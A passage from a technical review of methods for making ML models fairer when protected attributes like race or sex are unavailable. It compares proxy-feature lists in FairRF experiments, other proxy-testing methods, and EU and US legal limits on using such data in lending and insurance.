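| One feature replaced | 0.834 ± 0.002 | 0.030 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.006 | 0.653 ± 0.006 | 0.219 ± 0.023 | 0.154 ± 0.019 |
| Random lists | 0.830 ± 0.001 | 0.041 ± 0.012 | 0.057 ± 0.007 | 0.637 ± 0.006 | 0.226 ± 0.028 | 0.161 ± 0.016 |
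| Best single feature | 0.830 ± 0.002 | 0.029 ± 0.008 | 0.067 ± 0.002 | 0.648 ± 0.007 | 0.183 ± 0.016 | 0.164 ± 0.013 |
| All features | 0.835 ± 0.001 | 0.035 ± 0.005 | 0.068 ± 0.003 | 0.651 ± 0.004 | 0.235 ± 0.012 | 0.168 ± 0.008 |
| Equal weights | 0.822 ± 0.002 | 0.065 ± 0.007 | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 0.631 ± 0.011 | 0.256 ± 0.025 | 0.159 ± 0.018 |
| Removal | 0.801 ± 0.010 | 0.124 ± 0.004 | 0.071 ± 0.002 | 0.595 ± 0.024 | 0.205 ± 0.049 | 0.185 ± 0.024 |

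On COMPAS, the chosen list did better than every alternative on both gaps and on accuracy. The random lists lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and narrowed the gaps by only 0.016 and 0.010. The standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is √((s₁² + s₂²) / 5), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. For the random lists, the standard errors are also 0.016 and 0.010, so there is no good evidence that these lists narrowed either gap. The chosen list narrowed the equal opportunity gap by 0.076, more than five standard errors.

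With one feature replaced, the list kept only 30% of the improvement in the equal opportunity gap and 61% of the improvement in the demographic parity gap. A list of every feature kept about a tenth of each improvement. This may be because FairRF puts the most weight on the features least related to its predictions, and a longer list is likely to contain more of them.

The results on Adult are much less sensitive to the list. Every list that used learned weights reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.089 to between 0.057 and 0.068, and the random lists reduced it most. The chosen list did better on the equal opportunity gap, at 0.025 against 0.041 for the random lists. The chosen and random lists differ by about two and a half standard errors on each gap, so domain knowledge seems to have helped with one and hurt with the other. The differences are small in practice. Zhao and colleagues'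 test data would include about 490 women who earn more than $50,000, and the 0.016 difference in the equal opportunity gap is equivalent to raising the scores of eight of them from 0 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that FairRF can still work when developers have little domain knowledge, but the Adult result has other possible explanations. The penalty may have pulled all the scores closer together, which narrows the gap whichever features are on the list. Some of the random lists probably also included features from the chosen list. If Zhao and colleagues drew three features from the 12 that Zhu and Wang count in Adult, each random list had a 62% chance of including at least one of the chosen features. They report only the average of the five lists, which could hide one that made the model less fair.

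Equal weights gave worse results than most changes to the list. On Adult, they widened the equal opportunity gap from 0.046 in the unmitigated model to 0.065. Zhu and Wang tried a similar penalty on the same three features, apparently without learned weights, and got a gap of 0.061. Zhao and colleagues' theory doesn't easily explain this, because equal weights are the version that gives substantial weight to relationship, by far the strongest proxy for sex among the listed features they measured. The correction may have overshot. Both gaps are absolute values, so a gap of 0.065 could mean that high-earning women now had higher average scores than high-earning men.

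How a developer uses the list of proxy features can matter more than which features are on it. On the Adult dataset, penalising three random features gave better accuracy and smaller fairness gaps than deleting the three chosen ones. Deleting the chosen features raised the equal opportunity gap to 0.124.

The results also depend on the type of model. Those in the table come from a neural network, but Zhao and colleagues also applied FairRF to a linear model and a support vector machine. On COMPAS, the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.241 to 0.162 with the support vector machine, much as it did with the network. With the linear model it fell only from 0.215 to 0.201, a smaller improvement than the random lists produced in the network.

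### Omission and tuning

None of these versions isolates the effect of leaving out an important proxy. Replacing a feature leaves out one feature and wrongly adds another, so either change could explain the lost benefit on COMPAS. The best-single-feature version shortens the list but keeps the most effective feature, the one a developer should worry most about leaving out. A better test would drop each listed feature in turn without replacing it. Ceccon and colleagues deleted proxies one at a time, but from models with no fairness correction.

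Zhao and colleagues also did not test how FairRF performs when the developer has to tune it without data on the protected attribute. They used a grid search on validation data to choose the penalty strength, η, and β, which spreads the penalty over the features. They set η to 0.3 and β to 0.5 for Adult, and η to 0.15 and β to 0.8 for COMPAS. They don't state the exact criterion for the main comparison, but in their case study of the learned weights the criterion included fairness, which a developer without that data can't check.

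On Adult, they tried values of η between 0.2 and 0.4 and found that a stronger penalty made predictions fairer, but that accuracy could fall sharply beyond a certain point. A developer without data on sex would see the fall in accuracy but could not measure any improvement in fairness. They might stop strengthening the penalty too early, or accept a large loss of accuracy without making predictions any fairer.

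Each version was tuned separately, so the table compares the lists under favourable conditions. The best single feature has a further advantage because it was found by trying every candidate and comparing the results. Chaudhari and colleagues object that FairRF needs the protected attribute even to identify related features, because a developer has to measure the correlations. The method doesn't require this, since it accepts a list based on expert judgement alone. But the objection is fair when applied to the evidence, because the experiments don't show how well a list works when the developer never sees the attribute.

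### Rerunning FairRF

Lin and Booth ran FairRF again in 2026 to compare it with their own mixture-model method. They used five random splits of the data, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

| Dataset | Version | Accuracy | Equal opportunity column | Demographic parity column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Original | 0.832 ± 0.001 | 0.025 ± 0.009 | 0.066 ± 0.004 |
| Adult | Replication | 0.846 ± 0.009 | 0.041 ± 0.004 | 0.075 ± 0.006 |
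| COMPAS | Original | 0.661 ± 0.009 | 0.166 ± 0.022 | 0.143 ± 0.021 |
| COMPAS | Replication | 0.676 ± 0.014 | 0.130 ± 0.013 | 0.135 ± 0.007 |

On Adult, the replication was more accurate than the original but less fair, which could mean that Lin and Booth used a weaker penalty. On COMPAS, it was better on every measure. This supports the claim that FairRF can narrow the gaps on COMPAS with little loss of accuracy, but the differences between the original and the replication make the exact figures look unreliable. Rerunning the method on Adult raised the equal opportunity figure from 0.025 to 0.041, exactly the same increase as replacing the chosen feature list with random ones produced in the original experiment.

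The two equal opportunity figures are not quite comparable, however. Lin and Booth also compare false positive rates, among people whose true outcome is negative, and report whichever difference is larger. This broader measure is usually called the equalised odds gap, and for the same predictions it can't be smaller than the equal opportunity gap. The 0.041 on Adult may therefore reflect a difference in false positive rates. On COMPAS, the replication's lower figure is more impressive because it uses the broader measure.

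Lin and Booth's demographic parity column also mixes two measures. For their own method, it contains a distance between average outcomes, but they don't say clearly which measure they used for the FairRF replication.

The COMPAS feature list may also contribute to the differences. For their own method, Lin and Booth dropped the score text, which nearly duplicates the decile score, and added other features so that the list could identify two hidden groups. If the score text adds nothing to the ten-level decile score, the original list amounts to the decile score and sex. Their 20 possible combinations give 19 independent frequencies, too few to determine the model's 21 unknowns: the size of one group, and nine decile probabilities and one sex probability for each group. Adding age in three bands raises the number of frequencies to 59 but the number of unknowns to only 25.

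FairRF has no such requirement, but a duplicate can still distort it. With equal weights, for example, two copies of the score would receive two-thirds of the penalty. Lin and Booth say they followed Zhao and colleagues' set-up for the comparison methods, so their FairRF run probably used the original list. They also reduced race to two categories, which could by itself change the measured gaps.

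Other papers add less independent evidence than they seem to. Zhu and Wang's results for the unmitigated model and FairRF on Adult match Zhao and colleagues' to the third decimal place, as do Lin and Booth's figures for the original methods, so they are probably copies. *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (2024) takes its FairRF results from a 2022 paper by Chai, Jang and Wang. In those results, on a version of COMPAS with 6,150 African American and white defendants, FairRF had a demographic parity gap of 0.215, compared with 0.143 in the original paper and 0.135 in the replication. Its equalised odds gap of 0.257 was the widest of all the methods compared. The table has no unmitigated model, so we can't tell from it whether FairRF helped. The paper warns that methods of this kind need careful selection of both the proxies and the fairness metric.

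*FairRF* (2026) describes a different method with the same name, which searches for models that balance several objectives, so it is not a replication.

### When fairness for proxy groups reaches the real groups

A developer can also correct a model directly for proxy groups, such as customers with different surnames, and hope that the real groups benefit. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, tested this at Google:

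1. Take a classifier that has already been trained.
2. Add a separate adjustment to the scores of each proxy group, and choose the adjustments that make the classifier fairest to those groups on the training data.
3. Measure fairness for the real groups on new data.

As a control, the adjustments were also chosen to maximise accuracy instead of fairness. If the control helps the real groups just as much, the improvement comes from the extra flexibility, not the fairness goal.

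They tested two goals, accurate coverage and equal opportunity. Accurate coverage means that the share of positive predictions in each group matches that group's share of positive outcomes. Unlike demographic parity, it allows the share of positive predictions to differ between groups, so a model with accurate coverage on Adult would still predict a high income for about 31% of men and 11% of women. The table shows the average error across the real groups in percentage points (lower is better).

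| Goal and real groups | Proxy groups | No correction | Proxy correction | Control | Correction on real groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: business size | Number of photos | 9.28 | 6.63 | 9.17 | 0.31 |
| Coverage: 500 providers | 100 bands by provider size | 16.11 | 13.94 | Not reported | 6.31 |
| Coverage: 16 regions | Chain business or not | 4.49 | 4.14 | 7.92 | 2.57 |
| Coverage: sex, Adult | Race | 2.82 | 1.47 | 3.62 | 0.48 |
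| Coverage: race, Adult | Sex | 3.73 | 2.23 | 3.77 | 2.14 |
| Equal opportunity: sex, Adult | Race | 6.04 | 5.58 | 5.40 | 0.43 |
| Equal opportunity: race, Adult | Sex | 8.66 | 8.53 | 8.14 | 4.71 |

For accurate coverage, correcting for the proxy groups achieved between 18% and 94% of the improvement from correcting for the real groups. Gupta and colleagues were surprised that sex and race worked so well as proxies for each other. A likely explanation is that the classifier made the same kind of error for everyone. Suppose 24% of people in every group earn more than $50,000, but the model predicts this for only 21% of each group. Adjusting the scores of men and women until the model predicts the right share for both would also fix most of the error for each race, even if sex had nothing to do with race.

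The equal opportunity results are much worse. The proxies achieved only 8% and 3% of the possible improvement, and in both cases the control, which ignored fairness, did slightly better. Gupta and colleagues suspect that equal opportunity is a more fragile goal because it depends on how outcomes are distributed within each group. This result is more relevant to a lender than the success with coverage, because accurate coverage does not change differences in the groups' recorded outcomes.

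More detailed proxy groups reduced the coverage error in the experiment with providers. The error fell to 15.90 when providers were divided by size into 2 bands, 14.96 with 50 bands and 13.94 with 100, while accuracy fell from 66.8% with no correction to 65.9% with 100 bands. But small groups can cause overfitting. When Gupta and colleagues used 24 languages as a proxy for 35 countries, the coverage error for countries fell from 15.3 to 6.3 points on the training data but rose from 21.9 to 23.9 on new data. Correcting for the countries themselves did no better, with an error of 24.1. Limiting the correction to the ten largest languages, each with at least 300 training examples, reduced the error to 20.8.

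Gupta and colleagues also prove a result about when a proxy can help. Every possible version of a model can be treated as a point on a map, where one region contains the models that are fair to the real groups and another contains those that are fair to the proxy groups. A proxy correction moves the model to the nearest point in the proxy region. If the two regions overlap and neither has dents or holes, this move can't take the model further from the overlap. The proof also assumes that moving the same distance in any direction reduces performance by the same amount.

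This guarantee is weak because a model can get closer to the overlap and still have a wider gap between the real groups. If the regions don't overlap, a correction can make both fairness and accuracy worse. Generali Lince and colleagues found in their simulations that correcting for a guessed attribute left unavoidable unfairness towards the real groups.

Gupta and colleagues expect proxies to work better in less flexible models, though they didn't test this. Zhao and colleagues' results partly support this. On Adult, FairRF narrowed the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity more in the linear model and the support vector machine than in the neural network. On COMPAS, the linear model improved most on demographic parity but least on equal opportunity.

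### Dropping features from the model

Some recent work varies which features the model receives, without applying a proxy correction. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether common advice about fairness still holds when the data change slightly. They used algorithms to infer a causal graph from the Adult dataset, estimated the strength of each link, and generated artificial datasets from the result. Several graphs fitted the data equally well but differed in the direction of some arrows. For example, sex influences occupation in one graph, and that arrow is reversed in another.

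They then trained logistic regressions with different features left out. On data from the graph in which sex influences occupation, dropping hours worked and marital status widened the equal opportunity gap by 0.15, while dropping education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 0.13. When the data came from the graph with that arrow reversed, every set of dropped features narrowed the gap, by up to 0.13. A developer could therefore find that dropping the same features widens the gap on one dataset and narrows it on a very similar one.

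These differences are larger than any between lists in Zhao and colleagues' Adult experiment, but the artificial data may exaggerate them. Two graphs that fit the data equally well should in principle generate the same data, so at least part of the difference must come from chance or approximations in the simulation. It is also hard to interpret the arrow from occupation to sex as causal.

Even so, the results are consistent with evidence that deleting features from real data has unpredictable effects. Zhao and colleagues widened the equal opportunity gap on Adult by deleting three features, while Monjezi and colleagues narrowed it by deleting a list that included two of those three.

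Monjezi and colleagues tried three standard tools for automatic feature selection, which keep the features most useful for predicting the outcome. On the Adult simulations, two of them usually widened the fairness gap but occasionally narrowed it, and the third consistently widened it.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports a more orderly pattern under a different definition of fairness. The experiment started with a one-feature model and added the other features in the order they appeared in the dataset, always leaving out the protected attribute. Total unfairness, the sum of two components, fell fairly steadily as the number of features grew. But each component's share of the total shifted, and sometimes its sign changed. A developer who tracked only one component could conclude that an added feature had made the model less fair even though total unfairness had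 fallen.

### Findings that recur and findings from one dataset

The most consistent finding is that changing the features can affect the two gaps differently. Random lists narrowed the demographic parity gap on Adult more than the chosen list did, but they narrowed the equal opportunity gap less. Equal weights and deletion narrowed one gap on Adult while widening the other. Gupta and colleagues' proxies also worked for one fairness goal and failed for another on the same data.

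There is also fairly good evidence that penalising a plausible list of proxy features narrows the demographic parity gap. The gap narrowed on all three of Zhao and colleagues' datasets, with every type of model they reported, and again in Lin and Booth's replication. The size of the improvement is much less certain because it varied so much between the original study and the replication.

There is less evidence on choosing the right list. Only the Adult results suggest that random lists work nearly as well as chosen ones, and only the COMPAS results show that one wrong feature can remove most of the benefit. Zhao and colleagues say LSAC gave similar results but don't report the figures, and since Adult and COMPAS disagree, it isn't clear which one LSAC resembled. The harm from equal weights is clear only on Adult, although two papers found it there.

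Gupta and colleagues' evidence on equal opportunity also comes only from Adult. Their coverage results come from more datasets, but the others describe businesses, providers, languages and countries. None of the experiments that compared proxy lists used loan decisions. The COMPAS results are probably the more useful warning for a lender whose features reveal race only weakly, because the choice of list made the most difference there.

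## How a proxy list can be tested, and what data the law allows for it

A lender has to test its proxy list to find out whether the list is more like Zhao and colleagues' chosen features or their random ones. Which tests the lender can run depends on how much it knows about the protected attribute.

### With the attribute known for a sample of people

The most informative test uses a sample of the lender's own applicants whose race it knows. A US lender that can't record race on its application forms may still be able to collect such a sample, because the rules make an exception for self-tests. Another option, suggested in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, is a data intermediary, a trusted third party that holds demographic data and lets a company test its models without seeing the data.

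A few hundred people are enough to catch large mistakes. With 400 people, a measured correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.29. The lender could easily distinguish the relationship feature in the Adult dataset (0.58) from age (0.05), but couldn't reliably rank two features with correlations of 0.15 and 0.20. Small groups need a larger sample, since a group that makes up 3% of applicants would supply only 12 of the 400 people.

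The lender should test the whole list as well as each feature. It can train three models to predict race, one from the listed features, one from the unlisted features and one from all of them, and test each on people held back from training. If the lender plans to delete the listed features, it should rely mainly on the second model, which shows how much information about race would remain. If it plans to penalise them, it should compare the first model with the third. Suppose the listed features explain 30% of the variation in race and all the inputs together explain 34%. By the earlier formula, predictions uncorrelated with the listed features could have a correlation with race of at most √(0.34 − 0.30), or 0.2. If all the inputs explained 66%, the limit would be 0.6, and the list would need more features.

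#### Looking for revealing values

A feature can reveal race for a few people and still look harmless on average. Sharma's detection test, the one that decides which features his adjuster alters, looks for those people directly:

1. Divide the feature into regions. Each category is a region, and a numerical feature can be split into, say, ten bands with equal numbers of people.
2. Calculate the share of people in each region who belong to the group.
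3. Flag the feature as a proxy if the highest share is at least T.

The threshold T depends on the group's share of the population, π, and on B, the strength of evidence the developer requires:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

A member of the group must be B times as likely as a non-member to fall in the region. With π = 0.2 and B = 19, T is 3.8 / 4.6, or 0.826. The formula is Bayes' rule. The odds that a random person belongs to the group are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 19 gives odds of 19 to 4, or a probability of 19/23.

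A fixed threshold, though simpler, would treat groups differently depending on their size. A threshold of 95% requires a likelihood ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and 614 for one that makes up 3%, so the test would almost never flag a feature that reveals a small minority.

In one simulation, Sharma created a feature with a narrow range in which 82.6% of people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population. The feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, while the highest share in any band averaged 0.78. The test came much closer than correlation to finding the proxy, but at B = 19 it would still usually miss it, because 0.78 is below the threshold. The average probably fell short because the bands didn't line up exactly with the narrow range. When Sharma made the evidence about twice as strong, the highest share rose to 0.86, enough to flag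 the feature.

Correlation is also a weak baseline here. Cramér's V, an older measure of association between categories, gave the same feature a score of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did worse on a revealing value that only 1% of people had, scoring it 0.16 even though the highest share for that value was 0.74.

Sharma also ran the test on Adult with B = 19. The table shows some of the results. The correlation is between having the value and belonging to the group.

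| Value | Group | People with the value | Share in the group | Threshold | Flagged | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship: husband | Men | 19,716 | 100.0% | 97.5% | Yes | 0.58 |
| Married to a civilian | Men | 22,379 | 88.9% | 97.5% | No | 0.43 |
| Relationship: wife | Women | 2,331 | 99.9% | 90.4% | Yes | 0.32 |
| Occupation: private household service | Women | 242 | 94.2% | 90.4% | Yes | 0.09 |
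| Native country: Haiti | Black | 75 | 96.0% | 66.8% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Native country: Dominican Republic | Other race | 103 | 20.4% | 13.7% | Yes | 0.10 |

In Zhao and colleagues' proxy list for sex, marital status was a better choice than it seemed, because 89% of the people with a civilian spouse in this dataset are men. The test flagged no range of ages for either sex, which is further evidence that including age was a mistake.

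The test is less suitable for choosing features to penalise. It does not flag being married, but that feature has a correlation of 0.43 with sex, so penalising it could considerably narrow the gap between men and women. It does flag working in private household service, but this applies to only 242 people, so penalising it would barely affect the gap. A developer should also measure correlation, and use Sharma's test to find small groups of people whom a model could single out.

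Whether a feature passes can also depend on the choice of B. For the California data, where education was a proxy for belonging to "some other race", Sharma used B = 3, which gave a threshold of 0.28. Education narrowly failed, because a cautious estimate of the group's share among the least educated people was 0.29. With B = 19, the threshold would have been 0.72 and education would have passed easily. To guide the choice, he suggests calculating the strength of evidence in features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This would make decisions more consistent, but it would also build any past leniency into the standard.

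Small samples make features look more revealing than they are, because the test picks out the highest share. If a feature is unrelated to membership of a group that makes up 20% of the population, and each of its ten bands contains 20 people, the highest share will average about a third. Sharma therefore recommends comparing T with the lower end of an interval around each share. Of the 30 people from Thailand in Adult, 83% are in the Asian and Pacific Islander group, but the lower end of the interval is 70%.

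A lender could run the test with estimated race, but errors in the estimates pull every share towards the average. Suppose an estimator gives group members a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A region where 95% of people belong to the group would appear to have a share of only 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. The adjustment fails if the estimator uses the feature under test, so a lender can't test postcode against estimates of race based on addresses.

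The test examines one feature at a time, so it misses complex proxies. A partial remedy is to treat the output of the model that predicts race from all the features as one more feature, and check whether almost everyone in its highest band belongs to one group.

### With the attribute in another dataset

Sometimes one organisation holds data on the protected attribute and another builds the model. For this case, *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the first organisation train a proxy, a formula that scores each person from their ordinary features, and give it to the second. The proxy has to give correct group error rates for any model the second organisation might build, but it doesn't have to identify each person's group correctly.

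Suppose the data holder has records on 1,000 people, 300 of them from group B. A model makes mistakes about 100 people, including 45 from group B, so its error rate for group B is 45/300, or 15%. A proxy gives each of those 100 people a score of 0.45 and each of the other 900 a score of about 0.283. The scores add up to 45 among the mistakes and 300 overall, which gives the correct error rate of 15%. But no score is above 0.5, so the proxy can't reliably identify anyone as a member of group B.

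Another model would make different mistakes, so Diana and colleagues require the proxy's scores to add up correctly over the mistakes of every model in a large family, such as all linear classifiers, a condition called multiaccuracy. Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the proxy to predict the attribute as closely as possible, and the other finds the model in the family whose mistakes the proxy miscounts most and adds a penalty for that miscount. If training brings every group's estimated error rate within 0.01 of the real one, a model with equal estimated rates will have real rates that differ by at most 0.02.

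The guarantee requires the two organisations' data to come from the same population and the developer's model to belong to the chosen family. Unless the goal is demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcomes, the data holder also needs either outcome labels from tasks like the developer's or a limited family of formulas that includes the one that produced the developer's labels. With such a family, it can train the proxy without labels. A good proxy must also exist among the formulas the data holder considers, which it can verify only by finding one.

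Diana and colleagues tested the method on census survey data from New York State, with six prediction tasks and with race, sex and age as protected attributes. When they predicted income using the proxy for race, the gap in error rates was about 0.003 wider than with recorded race, and the overall error rate was about 0.01 higher. The proxy for age did almost as well as the real attribute, but for sex the narrowest gap with the proxy was about 0.007 wider than with recorded sex. These are good results, though the gaps were at most about 0.05 to begin with. They also trained the proxy and the models on the same survey, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the developer's population is different.

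On some tasks the proxy failed and the resulting models broke the fairness limit, but the data holder could have detected every such failure during training. The data holder can therefore test a list by building the proxy from the listed features alone and measuring how badly it miscounts the worst model's mistakes. If the miscount remains large, either the list is missing something or the formulas are too simple, and adding the unlisted features helps to show which.

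### With only an imperfect estimate of the attribute

A developer with an estimate of each person's attribute can calculate the widest gap consistent with the estimate's error rate. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) derived such bounds and showed that no method can recover the exact gap without strong assumptions or some data with both the attribute and the outcome. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) gives a simpler version that requires only the overall rates of each kind of labelling error, which the developer can take from the dataset used to build the estimator.

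Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and an estimator that labels 98% of them correctly. It wrongly labels 10 people as group A and 10 as group B. Among applicants who would repay, 200 have the label A and 200 have the label B. The lender approves 160 of the first 200 and 150 of the second, so the measured equal opportunity gap is 0.05. The real gap depends on who the mislabelled people are:

| | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | A minus B |
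|---|---|---|---|
| According to the labels | 160/200 = 0.80 | 150/200 = 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Lender approved the 10 mislabelled members of A and refused the 10 mislabelled members of B | 170/200 = 0.85 | 140/200 = 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Lender did the opposite | 150/200 = 0.75 | 160/200 = 0.80 | −0.05 |

When the two kinds of error are equally common, Bharti and colleagues' formula for the largest possible gap is:

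Largest gap = measured gap + u × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂)

Here u is the share of all applicants wrongly placed in each group, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of all applicants who would repay and are labeled A and B, respectively. In the example, the result is 0.05 + 0.01 × (5 + 5) = 0.15, as in the table.

The bound widens quickly as the estimator gets worse. An estimator that mislabelled 40 people each way would still be 92% accurate, but the largest possible gap would be 0.45. On Adult, Zhu and Wang's inferred attribute was wrong for about a quarter of people, so bounds based on it would be almost uninformative. The formula also stops applying once the mislabelled people outnumber either the approved or the refused people in a labelled group. In practice, it suits an accurate estimator much better than a few hand-picked features.

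Bharti and colleagues tested the bounds on a model that detects abnormal conditions in chest X-rays, using a second model to estimate each patient's sex, which it got wrong 2.3% of the time. Before correction, the equal opportunity gap could have been as large as about 0.10, and their method reduced this limit to 0.06.

Their method sometimes deliberately leaves a small gap between the labelled groups. Closing that gap completely gives the best guarantee only if the two kinds of labelling error are equally common. In a simulation where all the errors were of one kind, closing it raised the largest possible gap in false positive rates above the uncorrected model's. On the X-rays, however, the simpler correction left a smaller real gap than their method did. A developer without data on sex couldn't have known this when choosing between the method with the better guarantee and the one that happened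 to work better.

### With no data on the attribute

A developer with no data on the attribute, and no good estimate of it, can still run a sensitivity analysis by drawing up several plausible proxy lists, correcting a separate model with each, and comparing the models' decisions. The alternative lists could leave out each feature in turn, add each feature the experts disagreed about, or come from a second team working independently.

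The share of decisions that differ between two proxy lists limits how much the choice between them can affect the demographic parity gap. Suppose a lender has 300 applicants, 100 of them from the smaller group, and the two lists lead to different decisions about 9 people. Even if all 9 are in the smaller group, its approval rate can change by at most 9 percentage points, so the two models' gaps can't differ by more than 0.09. In general, the limit is the share of decisions that differ divided by the smaller group's share of applicants. The lender can estimate the smaller group's share from official statistics.

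Agreement between the models doesn't show that any of them is fair, because every list could omit the same proxy. If the models disagree, the analysis can't show which is fairest. Accuracy is also a poor guide to fairness. When Zhao and colleagues replaced one feature on their COMPAS list, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but most of the improvement in the equal opportunity gap disappeared.

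Complaints are another source of evidence. *Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) uses decisions that people have flagged as biased to identify proxy features. In its example, a manager notices that a hiring tool has given low priority to a well-qualified candidate whose name suggests she is a Black woman.

The method assumes that the flagged people all belong to the same disadvantaged group. If race influences both postcode and surname, the two features will be related in the full data, even after accounting for other features. Among people of a single race, race no longer links them. The method therefore looks for pairs of features that are related in the full data but unrelated among the flagged people, and marks both as proxies. Some features may remain undecided after the results for all the pairs are combined, and the paper recommends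 removing those along with the proxies.

In tests on Adult and a German credit dataset, the method found 95% of the proxies that appear in causal graphs from earlier research. It also found every proxy in random simulated graphs where each pair of features had a 20% chance of being linked. When the chance was 50% or 75%, it found 83% and left the rest undecided. Results on real data were stable with more than 25 flagged records.

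But the experimenters created the flags by picking disadvantaged people who had bad outcomes, so the main assumption was true by design. Real complaints come from people who suspect bias and know how to object. In the Dutch student grants case, 97% of the lawyers' cases involved students with ethnic minority roots, which is close to what the method requires. A bank's complaints file might be much more mixed.

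Twenty-five records is also very few for showing that two features are unrelated. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 before a standard test can distinguish it from zero. Two features with a real correlation of 0.3 could seem related in the full data and unrelated among the complaints, and the method would mark them as proxies even if neither had anything to do with race. The method also doesn't identify the attribute that the flagged people share, which could be age or disability. Complaints are better for suggesting features to investigate than for approving a finished list.

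### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits most processing of sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for high-risk AI systems if the processing is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Providers outside the EU must also comply with the Act if they sell such systems there. The European Commission proposed changes to this part of the Act in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package, so developers should check the wording in force before relying on the exception. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so a developer correcting for either doesn't need the exception, although the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply.

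Using proxies usually doesn't avoid the restrictions on sensitive data, a question Papageorgiou (2024) considers in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*. The European Court of Justice treats data as sensitive if they can indirectly reveal sensitive information, so a postcode may count as sensitive when a developer uses it to infer ethnicity. The inferred ethnicity also counts as sensitive, even if it is wrong.

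Some legal scholars want a narrower rule because almost any data can reveal something sensitive. They would consider whether the developer meant to infer a sensitive attribute and how reliable the inference is. A reliability test would make weak proxies easier to use lawfully than strong ones, although strong proxies would usually correct more bias.

The legal position of a method like FairRF, which never estimates anyone's ethnicity, is less clear. Papageorgiou notes that the argument about intention may apply differently where proxies serve only as a rough signal of unfairness. A developer using FairWS or Lin and Booth's mixture model, which produce an estimate for each person, would find it harder to argue that the method doesn't process sensitive data.

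If the data are sensitive, the developer must show that no less intrusive method would reasonably do the job about as well. There are arguments on both sides when the alternative is asking people directly:

- Inferring ethnicity uses more personal data than asking for it, and people have no say in how the developer classifies them.
- A stored record of ethnicity is easier to misuse than a surname and a postcode, because nobody has to infer anything from it.
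- Recorded ethnicity generally gives more accurate measurements of bias.
- Asking everyone takes time and money, and may be impossible for people in an old dataset.

Papageorgiou concludes that the answer depends on the case. The word "strictly" may set a higher standard than the GDPR's usual test, and could mean that a developer must show that correcting the bias is impossible without sensitive data. The Act also requires the provider to record why the processing was necessary. A developer who had compared the proxies with recorded data for a sample could cite the results in that record, but one who chose proxies only because they were convenient would struggle to justify the processing.

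### What US law allows

The main US change in 2026 is an amendment that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its effective date was 21 July 2026, according to Compliance Alliance's *Final Rule* (2026), which reprints the CFPB's summary. The CFPB presents the amendment as a clarification of what the Act requires, but NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) says it guts the agency's fair lending enforcement. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

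The change makes disparate treatment the more important risk under this Act. Sharma says disparate treatment generally covers decisions that use proxies as well as those that use demographic information itself. A lender could therefore violate the Act by using a race proxy, even if the regulator no longer asks about the gap in approvals.

A correction based on proxies may raise the same problem, because the lender picks features that track race and uses them to change its decisions. Sharma's adjuster uses demographic data only during development, and he says that even this use has no settled legal status. The 2026 rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes run by for-profit lenders (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). These programmes aim to extend credit to groups that have historically had less access to it, so the restriction suggests that the CFPB is wary of deliberate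 help for particular groups. Testing a proxy list is probably safer than using it to change decisions, and a lender should get legal advice before changing decisions this way.

Some of the data for testing may also become scarcer. Small-business lending is one of the areas where lenders can collect demographic information, but a companion rule narrows the CFPB's 2023 requirements for such lending, according to KPMG (2026). The agency says this will improve the quality of the data, but lenders will probably also have fewer loans for which they can compare a proxy with the applicant's reported race.

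Some states are moving in the other direction on insurance. A Colorado law of 2021 prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms based on them, in ways that unfairly discriminate. As *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* describes, the state's insurance regulator published draft testing rules for life insurers in September 2023. Each year, an insurer would:

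1. Estimate each applicant's race from their name and address.
2. Compare approvals and premiums between the estimated groups, adjusting for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If a difference is statistically significant and larger than a set size, test individual variables to find out which outside data contribute to it.

The third step would in effect search for proxies. In June 2024, an industry group proposed a version that would give insurers more choice of method and adjust for the model's own output. That adjustment could defeat the purpose of the test, because if a model gave one group worse scores and the insurer applied them consistently, most of the difference would disappear from the result.

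New York gives insurers more freedom. A circular letter of July 2024 encourages them to measure whether their pricing and underwriting disproportionately harm protected groups, but doesn't prescribe a method. The state doesn't expect insurers to collect extra data on protected characteristics, and allows them to infer these with accepted statistical methods. Both states therefore accept tests based on estimated race, even though such estimates can overstate or understate a gap, as the North Carolina data showed.

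### A procedure for documenting and testing a list

1. **State what the list is for.** Name the protected attribute, the population and the fairness gap. Gupta and colleagues' proxies worked for one fairness goal and failed for another on the same data.
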